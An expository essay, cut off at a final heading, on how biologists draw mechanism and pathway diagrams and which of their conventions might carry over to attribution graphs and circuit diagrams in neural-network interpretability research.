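Machamer and colleagues compare two early drawings of how cells make proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew the energy source and the place where proteins form, but nothing that could put the amino acids in the right order. James Watson's 1954 drawing focused on DNA and RNA. Watson proposed that amino acids fitted into holes along the RNA, and that the shapes of the holes depended on the RNA's sequence. This would have explained the order, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and biologists found that this RNA was very similar in species with very different DNA, so its holes couldn't account for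 the species' different proteins. Watson's drawing made the process intelligible anyway, which is a good reason not to treat the fact that a diagram makes sense as evidence that it is correct.

### "Produces" and "is part of"

Inconsistent arrow styles confuse students, but arrows can also be ambiguous when their style is consistent. An arrow from A to B may mean that A produces B, or that A is part of how B happens.

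Abdin, Jacob and Kästner (2020), in *Disambiguating "Mechanisms" in Pharmacy*, found arrows with different meanings in a diagram of the thyroid hormones that they adapted from two textbooks. One arrow runs from the raw materials, iodine and the amino acid tyrosine, to the hormones they produce. Others show the steps that make up this reaction, down to the movement of electrons. Another, from the thyroid gland to the muscles, is shorthand for hormones that travel through the blood and affect muscle mass.

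In a simpler example, an arrow from MEK to phosphorylated ERK means that MEK produces phosphorylated ERK. Kohn's explicit version of such a step shows the three reactions, from binding to release, that make up this process. Listing them as further causes of phosphorylated ERK, in addition to the arrow, would count the same event twice.

Abdin and colleagues redraw the thyroid diagram in layers, with electrons at the bottom and health at the top, and name the design after Baumkuchen, a layered cake. Arrows run only within a layer and represent production. A cone connects a process to the lower-level processes that underlie it. The bottom layer depends on the discipline, since a physiologist may start with the reaction that makes the hormones while a chemist starts at a lower level.

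They acknowledge that the design has limits. Some arrows remain unidentified, and a cone shows only that something in one layer makes a difference to something in another, which could still be ordinary causation. The layers help when a biologist already knows which relation applies, but they can't determine an unknown relation.

### What a diagram adds to a description

Most of what a mechanism diagram shows could also be written out in sentences. The philosopher Laura Perini argued in 2005 that biologists still have reason to prefer diagrams, because the format suits explanations of what a system can do in terms of what its parts can do.

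Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the example of a metabolic feedback loop in which a cell turns pyruvate into acetyl-CoA, and any surplus acetyl-CoA inhibits the enzyme that makes pyruvate. A drawing shows the loop at once, whereas a text has to describe the steps in order and then return to the first. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also cite Larkin and Simon, who showed in 1987 that a diagram and a text can contain the same information and still differ in how easy they are to search and draw conclusions from.

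Position helps too, even in SBGN, where it has no formal meaning. Sheredos and Bechtel, in *Constructing Diagrams to Understand Phenomena and Mechanisms*, note that space on the page sometimes represents space in the cell but often just keeps the symbols apart. Jones and Wolkenhauer, who study how modellers work, call diagrams "locality aids" because they "group together information that is used together". For example, a modeller writing an equation for ERK needs to know everything that adds or removes its phosphate groups, and a good diagram shows these around a single node.

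A diagram doesn't move, so readers have to imagine its parts in action. Mary Hegarty studied this in 1992 by recording reaction times and eye movements while people worked out how simple pulley systems would behave. Her participants considered the pulleys one after another, although the pulleys in a real system turn together, and they found it much harder to reason backwards than forwards. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that people lose track of changes when many components affect one another. This would make imagining the motion least reliable for networks with several feedback loops.

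### Revising the diagram of a clock

Many organisms have an internal clock with a cycle of about 24 hours. In 1990 Hardin, Hall and Rosbash reported that the amount of RNA from the fruit-fly gene *period* rises and falls on this cycle, and that the timing changes in mutants with fast or slow clocks. They proposed that the gene's protein, PER, somehow reduces its own production.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Diagrams as Vehicles for Scientific Reasoning*, reproduce the diagram from that paper, which has question marks where the feedback loop should close. The feedback might come from PER itself, from another chemical that PER generates, or from the fly's behaviour, and it might act on the step from gene to RNA or the step from RNA to protein. The diagram therefore gave experimenters six combinations to test.

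By 2001 Harmer, Panda and Kay could draw the loop without those question marks. PER enters the nucleus attached to a protein called TIM. Neither can bind to DNA, so they act on another pair of proteins, CLK and CYC. The 2001 diagram had new question marks, including one for whatever binds to the DNA that controls the *clk* gene.

Sheredos and Bechtel followed revisions over a much shorter period, using dated drafts from a laboratory that studies the clock of a cyanobacterium. The clock protein, KaiC, gains and loses phosphate groups at two sites, which gives it four states. Paddock and colleagues had made four versions of KaiC, each imitating one state, and found that only one of them changed the activity of the genes. Their drawing of this result went through several stages:

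- **4 December 2012:** all four states appear, with lines to the genes from only one.
- **11 January 2013:** the three ineffective states are gone.
- **March 2013:** all four states return, because the researchers want to add a second pathway and don't know which state it starts from.
- **11 April 2013:** after several crowded versions, one circle replaces the four states, and genes that peak at dawn and at dusk have separate drawings.

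In a second paper from the laboratory, Cohen and colleagues reported that clock proteins gather at one end of the cell at night. By contrast, they added detail to their figure as they revised it. The first draft showed two states of KaiC, but the published figure shows all four, with extra pale copies to indicate that the many KaiC molecules in a cell are often in different states.

Sheredos and Bechtel suggest that scientists reach a unified understanding of their results only by trying to communicate them. The drafts fit this idea, but we can't use them to separate the effect of drawing from that of writing the paper and discussing it with colleagues over the same months. Factors other than understanding also shaped the final design, since Cohen preferred one of the rejected versions and kept using it in talks.

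### Does more detail explain more?

Machamer and colleagues write that a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. This could suggest that the best diagram is the one that shows the most, which would make the giant disease maps among the best explanations in biology.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who defend mechanistic explanation, reject that conclusion. In their view, a detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant, meaning that it makes a difference to the phenomenon being explained. The more of these details an explanation includes, the better, because they let a biologist answer more questions about what would happen if conditions changed. For example, ERK restrains MEK1 through a site on MEK1. A biologist can ignore that site when explaining why ERK became active, but may need it to explain why ERK's activity then fell.

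Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that researchers can ignore a mechanism's particular parts when its behaviour depends on the pattern of causal connections. On this view, researchers can explain the behaviour by using tools such as graph theory to work out how any mechanism connected that way will behave. Their example comes from research on network motifs.

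The feed-forward loop, in which X acts on Z both directly and through Y, illustrates their argument well. Suppose that Z is made only when X is on and Y has reached a level θ. If Y rises as 1 − e⁻ᵗ after X turns on, production of Z begins after a delay of

−ln(1 − θ)

The delay is 0.69 time units for θ = 0.5 and 2.3 for θ = 0.9, and a burst of X that lasts no longer than the delay produces no output from the loop. The formula holds for any three genes that fit this description, provided θ is between 0 and 1. A full description of one such network would include the genes' names and DNA sequences, but it wouldn't show which of those could change without affecting the result.

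Craver and Kaplan can agree that the names are irrelevant here, but point out that the abstract drawing still has to show that Z requires both X and Y. A biologist who wants to know whether a ten-minute burst will get through also needs the value of θ. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, likewise argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation does not require maximal detail. So the two sides disagree less about what to draw than about why the omissions help. Levy and Bechtel have the stronger argument on that point, because it is useful to know that a whole class of networks behaves alike, and more detail about one network can't show that.

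A diagram can also show something false, which is different from leaving something out. Sidzinska, Wallis and Hoffman (2025), in *Life Spirals*, criticise the usual diagram of a frog's life, which runs from egg to tadpole to adult and back to egg. Most of its arrows show one animal developing. The last arrow looks the same, so the diagram implies that an adult frog turns back into its own egg. They cite a survey of several hundred life cycle diagrams in which 81% were circular, and 99% of the circular ones were closed loops.

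Sidzinska and colleagues accept that a diagram can omit the fusion of sperm and egg for simplicity. Even if death can also be left out, since everyone knows animals die, they argue that the last arrow would still be wrong because there is no stage between a frog and an egg. They propose a spiral with solid arrows for development, dashed arrows for reproduction and a new number for each generation. An earlier experiment found that students answered questions about variation between generations better after seeing a straight-line diagram than a circular one, but Sidzinska and colleagues acknowledge that their spiral still needs testing.

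### Adding a simulation

A reader of the fruit-fly diagram can imagine PER building up, shutting down its gene and then decaying, but will find it much harder to work out whether the cycle will continue or die out. Dynamic mechanistic explanation therefore uses a diagram to identify the parts and a simulation to show what they do together.

In 1995 Albert Goldbeter drew the fly's loop with a variable or parameter beside each part and operation, and used the drawing to write an equation for each form of the molecules. With suitable values, the model oscillated indefinitely. A simplified version, with m for the RNA, p for PER outside the nucleus and n for PER inside it, is

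dm/dt = a/(1 + nʰ) − m

dp/dt = m − p

dn/dt = p − n

The exponent h determines how steeply PER represses its gene. When the oscillation is at the borderline between dying out and continuing, each of the three steps delays a swing by a sixth of a cycle and halves its size. Together they delay it by half a cycle, so that repression reinforces the next swing, and shrink it to an eighth. The oscillation therefore continues only if repression magnifies the swing more than eightfold, which requires h to be above 8 and a to be large enough (above about 5.7 when h = 10). When h = 2, the value in the model of two mutually repressing genes, the oscillation always dies out.

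In Goldbeter's diagram, PER also has to gain phosphate groups before it enters the nucleus. Adding one such step to the simplified model gives it four steps, and each needs to delay the swing by only an eighth of a cycle. Together, the four steps shrink the swing to a quarter of its size, so h only has to be above 4. Phosphorylation is therefore relevant to whether the clock keeps going, as Craver and Kaplan would require. But any other step with the same delay would have the same effect, which supports Levy and Bechtel.

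One objection is that the equations now provide the whole explanation. The eightfold requirement follows from the mathematics and would hold for any system that obeyed these equations, even one without proteins. The diagram, meanwhile, is the same whether the loop oscillates or settles to a steady state.

However, many sets of equations produce a regular cycle, and the mathematics alone doesn't show which of them describes a fly. The diagram connects m to an RNA that biologists can measure and n to a protein in a particular place. Biologists can therefore predict, for example, that the rhythm will stop if PER can't enter the nucleus. Even the eightfold requirement makes sense only in terms of the parts, because it comes from three steps that each delay and shrink the swing. Goldbeter showed that the proposed mechanism could produce a lasting rhythm, but it took experiments on flies to show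 that the parts were connected that way.

The objection holds against a diagram on its own. The 1990 drawing explains why PER production falls when PER is plentiful, but not why the cycle continues day after day.

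## How neural network circuits have been drawn, 2020 to 2026

### Microscopes, cells and organisms

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, took much of its vocabulary from biology. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues compared their close study of an image-recognition network to early work with microscopes. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that connected features form circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They presented these claims as speculative and modelled them on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was wrong.

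Some circuit drawings showed each neuron as a small picture of what it responds to, with lines for the connections. In one, detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies feed into a detector for cars.

Other researchers used different comparisons. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared interpreting neural networks to turning a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). In 2023 Anthropic compared it to explaining human behaviour through the activity of neurons in the brain.

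*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* took the biological comparison furthest. Lindsey and colleagues compared training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. They also compared features to cells, their tools to a microscope, and a map of connected features to a wiring diagram of the brain.

These comparisons are mostly about how to do research. In their 2025 review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of naturalists whose careful records of finches' beaks inspired the theory of evolution. An attribution graph is likewise meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by experiment. Lindsey and colleagues also expect different questions to need descriptions at different levels, as in biology. Neither point requires a circuit in a language model to resemble a signalling pathway.

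Anthropic's interpretability team has since focused less on complete wiring diagrams. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now spends more time on research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

### Making an attribution graph

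A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from "Dallas" to the final "is" in the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) contain the neurons and process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues turn one run of the model into a graph in six steps:

1. They replace the neurons with features, which are the units of a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Its training penalises both feature activity and errors in reproducing the MLP layers' output, so only about a hundred features are active at each token. They can reuse the same transcoder for every prompt.
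2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. They then hold these patterns fixed.
3. They add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
4. They calculate how much each node contributes directly to each later one.
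5. A program prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining features and group related ones into supernodes, such as "Texas".

Holding attention fixed in step 2 reduces step 4 to multiplication and addition:

contribution = activation of the source × strength of the connection

Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3, an error node contributes 1, and another feature contributes −1. The total is 5, and "say Austin" is active if its threshold is below 5.

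Because the graph holds attention fixed, it can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why the model moved it there. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acted mainly by changing the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add the result to the graph.

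The error nodes are a bigger problem. Without them, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these nodes. They also have no incoming edges, so anyone tracing a path back from "Austin" has to stop at one. According to the 2025 review, error nodes are often so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits.

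Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

The grouping in step 6 depends on the prompt. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. For a prompt about the meaning of "digital", the differences might matter. None of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed to explain the mechanisms.

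### Testing the Dallas graph

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

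The researchers chose their labels and groups before running these experiments, so they couldn't adjust the drawing to fit the results. But some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments was automatic, because their procedure holds the altered features at set values up to a chosen layer, and any direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore consider changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento", the most important evidence.

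Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt.

### Size and labour

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that the attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features for a short factual prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, kept about 40 to 80 features per graph when they pruned with a strict threshold and about 585 with a looser one.

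That is much smaller than the protein networks that turn into hairballs. Unlike proteins, though, the features don't already have names, so a person has to label them and decide which ones belong together. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours.

Making a graph has become easy. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free program and a website, hosted by Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate and explore graphs. By the time of the 2025 review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs, which would take at least 7,000 hours to annotate by hand.

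Graphs of image generators are larger still, because one feature can be active in many parts of a picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes graphs with a median of about 10,000 nodes. Merging the copies of each feature reduces this to 900–1,000, and pruning leaves roughly 400. The researchers built about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, so they probably did not inspect most of the nodes.

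### Three ways to automate the labels

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, tests each feature on several related sentences. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin". One feature was active on the word "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. In the other sentences it was also active on "as" and "the" where they led up to "capital". The method's fixed rules therefore classed it as a feature that promotes "capital" as an upcoming word. The method groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, and a researcher can check which rule put a feature there.

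The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the program sorted 458 of them into eight supernodes. A published human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo compared the two by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states. They suppressed the features for the original state and strengthened those for Texas. The model answered "Austin" for 40 states with the program's Texas groups, 38 with the human ones, and none with randomly chosen features.

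The program's groups account for more of the influence from the prompt to the answer than the human annotator's (53%, compared with 30%). But the annotator got nearly the same control over the answer with far fewer features, which supports using a small drawing if the aim is to show what matters most.

The method did less well on some other subjects. Swaps succeeded 73% of the time between all pairs of states and 78% between books, but only 42% for the founders of companies and 19% for painters. These are best-case figures, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any combination changed the answer.

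Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group nodes by what they do across a set of prompts. For each node, their program calculates which words in the prompt activate it and which possible answers it makes more or less likely. It scores how similar two nodes are on each measure and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. Two nodes with similarities of 0.9 for the words and 0.1 for the answers get

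2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

An ordinary average would give 0.5. The stricter formula separates nodes that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. When the program made 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every answer, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups themselves.

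One language model then describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's behaviour. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. For eight groups in the capitals circuit, human and automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored about the same on average (0.78 and 0.77). Automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the answer scored higher than human ones (0.81, compared with 0.65).

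Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature based on five text examples and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merges or drops groups that add little. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a graph of 585 features.

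They tested the program on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The program found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph didn't contain any. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely.

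The score of 97 may be inflated, because the instructions to GPT-5 mini give neighbouring states as an example of a group worth keeping. The instructions also exclude almost all features related to grammar. So a person still decided what the diagrams should omit, but did so once for all the graphs.

Arithmetic was harder for Patel and colleagues' program, whose labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. After they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit was wrong. A label such as "numbers" would cover both kinds of path. The labeling program also ignores the arrows, layers and token positions, which a person could use to tell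 such features apart.

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model rate them, and reviewed the ten highest-rated by hand, finding two that were interesting. In one, the prompt was about a highway that begins "to follow the North", and the model being studied continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the prompt never mentions water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

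### Who judges whether a label is clear?

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group.

| Groups | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
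| Made by the program from the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

A language model wrote the descriptions of the human groups too, so the comparison covers how people and the program sorted the features, not how well they named them. The feature test may also favour programs that group more features, because the nine wrong options are features nobody grouped. If an annotator groups only some of the Texas features, another Texas feature could appear as a wrong option. The program's score rose to 93.4% when it sorted the whole graph.

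ADAG and Patel's method both rely on language models to judge how clear their groups are. Birardi and Paulo's swaps are better evidence that a group affects the answer as its label suggests. But neither kind of test shows whether reading the finished diagram helps a person understand the model.

Researchers have used human judges to study related questions. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned features in psychophysical experiments, which measure perception. Mazur and colleagues showed people pairs of images made with and without a change to some features, and asked what differed without revealing which image was which. Pairs of annotators agreed well. The experiment established what the change did to the picture, but the annotators never saw a graph. Researchers could test the Dallas diagram by showing it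 to one group of readers and a written explanation to another, then asking both groups what the model will answer if the Texas features are suppressed.

### Features or neurons as nodes

Learned features became popular because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. *Zoom In* described a car detector that appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. If networks do this routinely, a graph of neurons would be very hard to label.

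But learned features have their own drawbacks. Researchers have to train another network and accept its errors. The features can also break up structure that the model uses. The 2025 review describes evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of numbers instead of the helix.

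In 2026 several groups argued for building circuits from neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neuron circuits can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, a common type of learned feature. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. In the capitals task, small sets of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state. ADAG uses these neuron circuits.

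In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected the example he had helped to publish in *Zoom In*, in which a combination of dog neurons supposedly held a hidden copy of the car detector. It did not, because no later part of the network reads that combination. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparently unrelated jobs are extensions of one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

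Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the two projects also measured different things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the apostle. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed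 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

"At once" is important here, because a neuron could pass this test and still mean different things in different prompts. Passing the test is enough for a graph of a single prompt. A general map of a model would need labels that hold for every prompt, so Cammarata's estimate is more relevant to such a map.

Researchers also disagree about how many nodes a circuit diagram needs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most active neurons in one model at each token, about 8% of the total, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,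 but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A graph for one answer may stay much smaller because it needs only the neurons that affect that answer, but these results give little reason to expect bigger models to be easier to draw.

The choice between features and neurons is less stark than these papers' titles suggest. Learned features can also respond to unrelated concepts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model links Michael Jordan to basketball, their supernode for Jordan included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Neurons still need grouping. ADAG sorts them into supernodes, and Patel and colleagues ran their own grouping program on neurons for the same 100 questions about capitals.

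## Which biological conventions carry over to neural network circuits

Researchers who draw neural network circuits have run into many of the problems biologists had with pathway maps, including ambiguous arrows, graphs too large to read and groupings that depend on who made them. The biologists' conventions may help, but some are based on facts about cells that aren't true of neural networks.

### How a network differs from a cell

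A biologist can measure only part of a cell, and a repeat of the same experiment may detect different interactions. A researcher with full access to a neural network can read and change every weight and activation, so the uncertainty is mostly about what those values mean. *circuit-tracer*, a free program for making attribution graphs, lets users set features to arbitrary values and see how the output changes.

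Features are harder to identify consistently than proteins. The identifier P28482 refers to ERK2 in every laboratory, but the "Texas" features have no agreed identifier, and a different transcoder would divide the model's activity differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in the first layer. Even within one transcoder, a concept may not have a feature of its own. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

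An attribution graph also describes just one prompt, and the usual method holds the attention patterns fixed. Suppose a text mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the predicted next word, "Sally", back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. A pathway map with the same gap would show Raf at the membrane but omit Ras, which recruits it there.

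Unlike biological pathways, a single forward pass, the run that produces one token, has no feedback loops, so nothing can oscillate or settle into a steady state. A careless drawing can still appear to contain a loop. In the layer-by-layer graph of the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the later layers. Merging these into one Copenhagen box and one Denmark box would make the arrows run both ways between them. Writing the layers on the boxes would prevent this mistake.

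Real feedback begins when the model writes more than one token, because each new token becomes part of its next input. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A diagram of how this plan affects the words before "rabbit" would need one graph per token, with an arrow from each output to the next input.

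### One meaning per arrow

Arrows in circuit diagrams, like those in informal pathway figures, can mean different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a circuit's edges as "information flow or transformation". Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers use "circuit" in many senses. In some, the edges are the network's weights, and in others they are estimates or experimental results.

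In the earlier example, a Texas feature with an activation of 4 has a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. An arrow between them could mean any of three things:

| Letter | Meaning of the arrow | In the example | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Connection weight | 0.5 | Any prompt, if the connection doesn't run through attention |
| C | Estimated contribution | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | One prompt, in the replacement model |
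| E | Effect confirmed by intervention | Found by experiment | The tested prompts, in the original model |

On a prompt that doesn't activate the Texas feature, its contribution is zero but the weight is still 0.5.

A large weight between two features may never matter, because the two may never be active together. Such weights can arise because millions of features share the same channels. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

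A large contribution in the graph may not match the experimental result. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of the first feature's influence on the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The estimates are a good guide to what to test, but the experiments are still necessary.

A letter on each arrow would distinguish the three meanings and, unlike colours or dashes, would remain clear in a photocopy. An E arrow should run from the group the researcher altered to the group that changed, even if other groups lie between them. For example, suppressing the Dallas features weakened both the Texas and the "say Austin" features. This supports an E arrow from Dallas to "say Austin", but doesn't show how much of the effect went through Texas and how much bypassed it. To find out, a researcher could suppress Dallas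 while keeping Texas at its original level.

### The Dallas circuit drawn three ways

The three SBGN languages show a system as influences, as processes or as independent rules. The drawings below apply each approach to the Dallas circuit. They are illustrations based on the published findings, not valid SBGN maps or new results.

**As influences (Activity Flow):**

```
Dallas  ──→ Texas ─────────→ say Austin ──→ "Austin"
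Dallas  ───────────────────→ say Austin
capital ──→ say a capital ─→ say Austin
```

This is close to the diagram that Lindsey and colleagues published. It shows both the two-step route and the shortcut, but not whether "say Austin" needs all of its inputs. In the same example, Texas contributes 2, "say a capital" contributes 3 and the other inputs cancel out. If the threshold is 4, the feature needs both, which matches SBGN's AND operator. If the threshold is 1, either is enough, which matches OR. If the threshold is 2.5, "say a capital" is enough alone but Texas isn't, so neither operator fits. Labelling the diagram with the threshold and the contributions would cover all three cases.

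**As processes (Process Description):**

```
Dallas @ "Dallas"     ──[same token]──→ Texas @ "Dallas"
Texas @ "Dallas"      ──[attention]───→ say Austin @ "is"
Dallas @ "Dallas"     ──[attention]───→ say Austin @ "is"
capital @ "capital"   ──[attention]───→ say a capital @ "is"
say a capital @ "is"  ──[same token]──→ say Austin @ "is"
say Austin @ "is"     ──[same token]──→ output "Austin"
```

The word after each @ is the token at which the features are active. These positions are plausible assumptions. The brackets show how the information travels, which an ordinary attribution graph does not show because it adds both kinds of route into one number. They also show which steps depend on the fixed attention patterns. The drawback is that the drawing grows with the length of the prompt, because a feature that is active at two tokens needs two nodes, just as a protein with two states does.

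The rule in SBGN Process Description that a process uses up its inputs doesn't fit neural network circuits. The Dallas features contribute to both the Texas and "say Austin" features without losing any activation. SBGN's way of drawing gene expression is a better model, because the gene influences the production of RNA without being used up.

**As rules (Entity Relationship):**

1. A feature for a city stimulates the feature for its state.
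2. "Capital" stimulates "say a capital".
3. A state feature and "say a capital" each stimulate the feature for saying that state's capital.

Of the three drawings, these rules go furthest beyond the evidence, because they cover many prompts while a single attribution graph supports only one instance of each rule. Other results give the rules some support. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland", the graph had the same shape, with California and "say Sacramento" in the matching places. According to Arora and colleagues, studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, another closed model and Llama 3.1 8B all found very similar two-step circuits.

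The third rule seems to work less well outside the United States. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to strengthen those features to change the answer. A mapmaker could list the tested cases beside each rule. The rules also don't show the order of events or the shortcut, which may depend on what the model has memorised about a particular city.

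### A stored graph with evidence for each edge

Circuit researchers already separate a graph from its drawing. In *circuit-tracer*, computing a graph, viewing it and testing it are separate steps, so two people can annotate the same graph differently. The SBGN rule that position has almost no meaning would need changing, because position in a circuit diagram may show a feature's token or layer. Ameisen and colleagues had to warn readers that the positions in some of their diagrams did not correspond to tokens. A drawing should state what position means, if anything.

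The stored graph could also hold the evidence for each arrow, as Kohn's notes and rxncon's references do for molecular interactions. For one arrow in the Dallas circuit, the record might be:

```
edge        Dallas → Texas
model       Claude 3.5 Haiku
features    cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features
prompt      Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is
estimate    contribution C, with attention fixed
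test        suppressed Dallas features
result      Texas features weakened
settings    strength of suppression, layers altered
members     list of the features in each group
```

In a neural network circuit diagram, the transcoder and the list of features in each group take the place of a protein identifier. This information doesn't make two graphs comparable, but it shows why a program can't simply match a group labeled "Texas" in one graph to a group with the same label in another. The intervention settings matter because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several choices for the last layer at which to alter features and used the one with the largest effect.

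Evidence is easier to collect here than in biology. Kohn cited hundreds of articles for his map, while a program could test every arrow in a small circuit. But outsiders can't repeat a test on a model whose weights are private. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, could not make graphs of the models it evaluated and used three small open ones instead. One of these had no transcoders, so the study analysed its responses with a related model and that model's transcoders, much as GenMAPP used human pathways for dogs. A record of the model and transcoder would show readers the substitution.

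### "No effect" and "not known"

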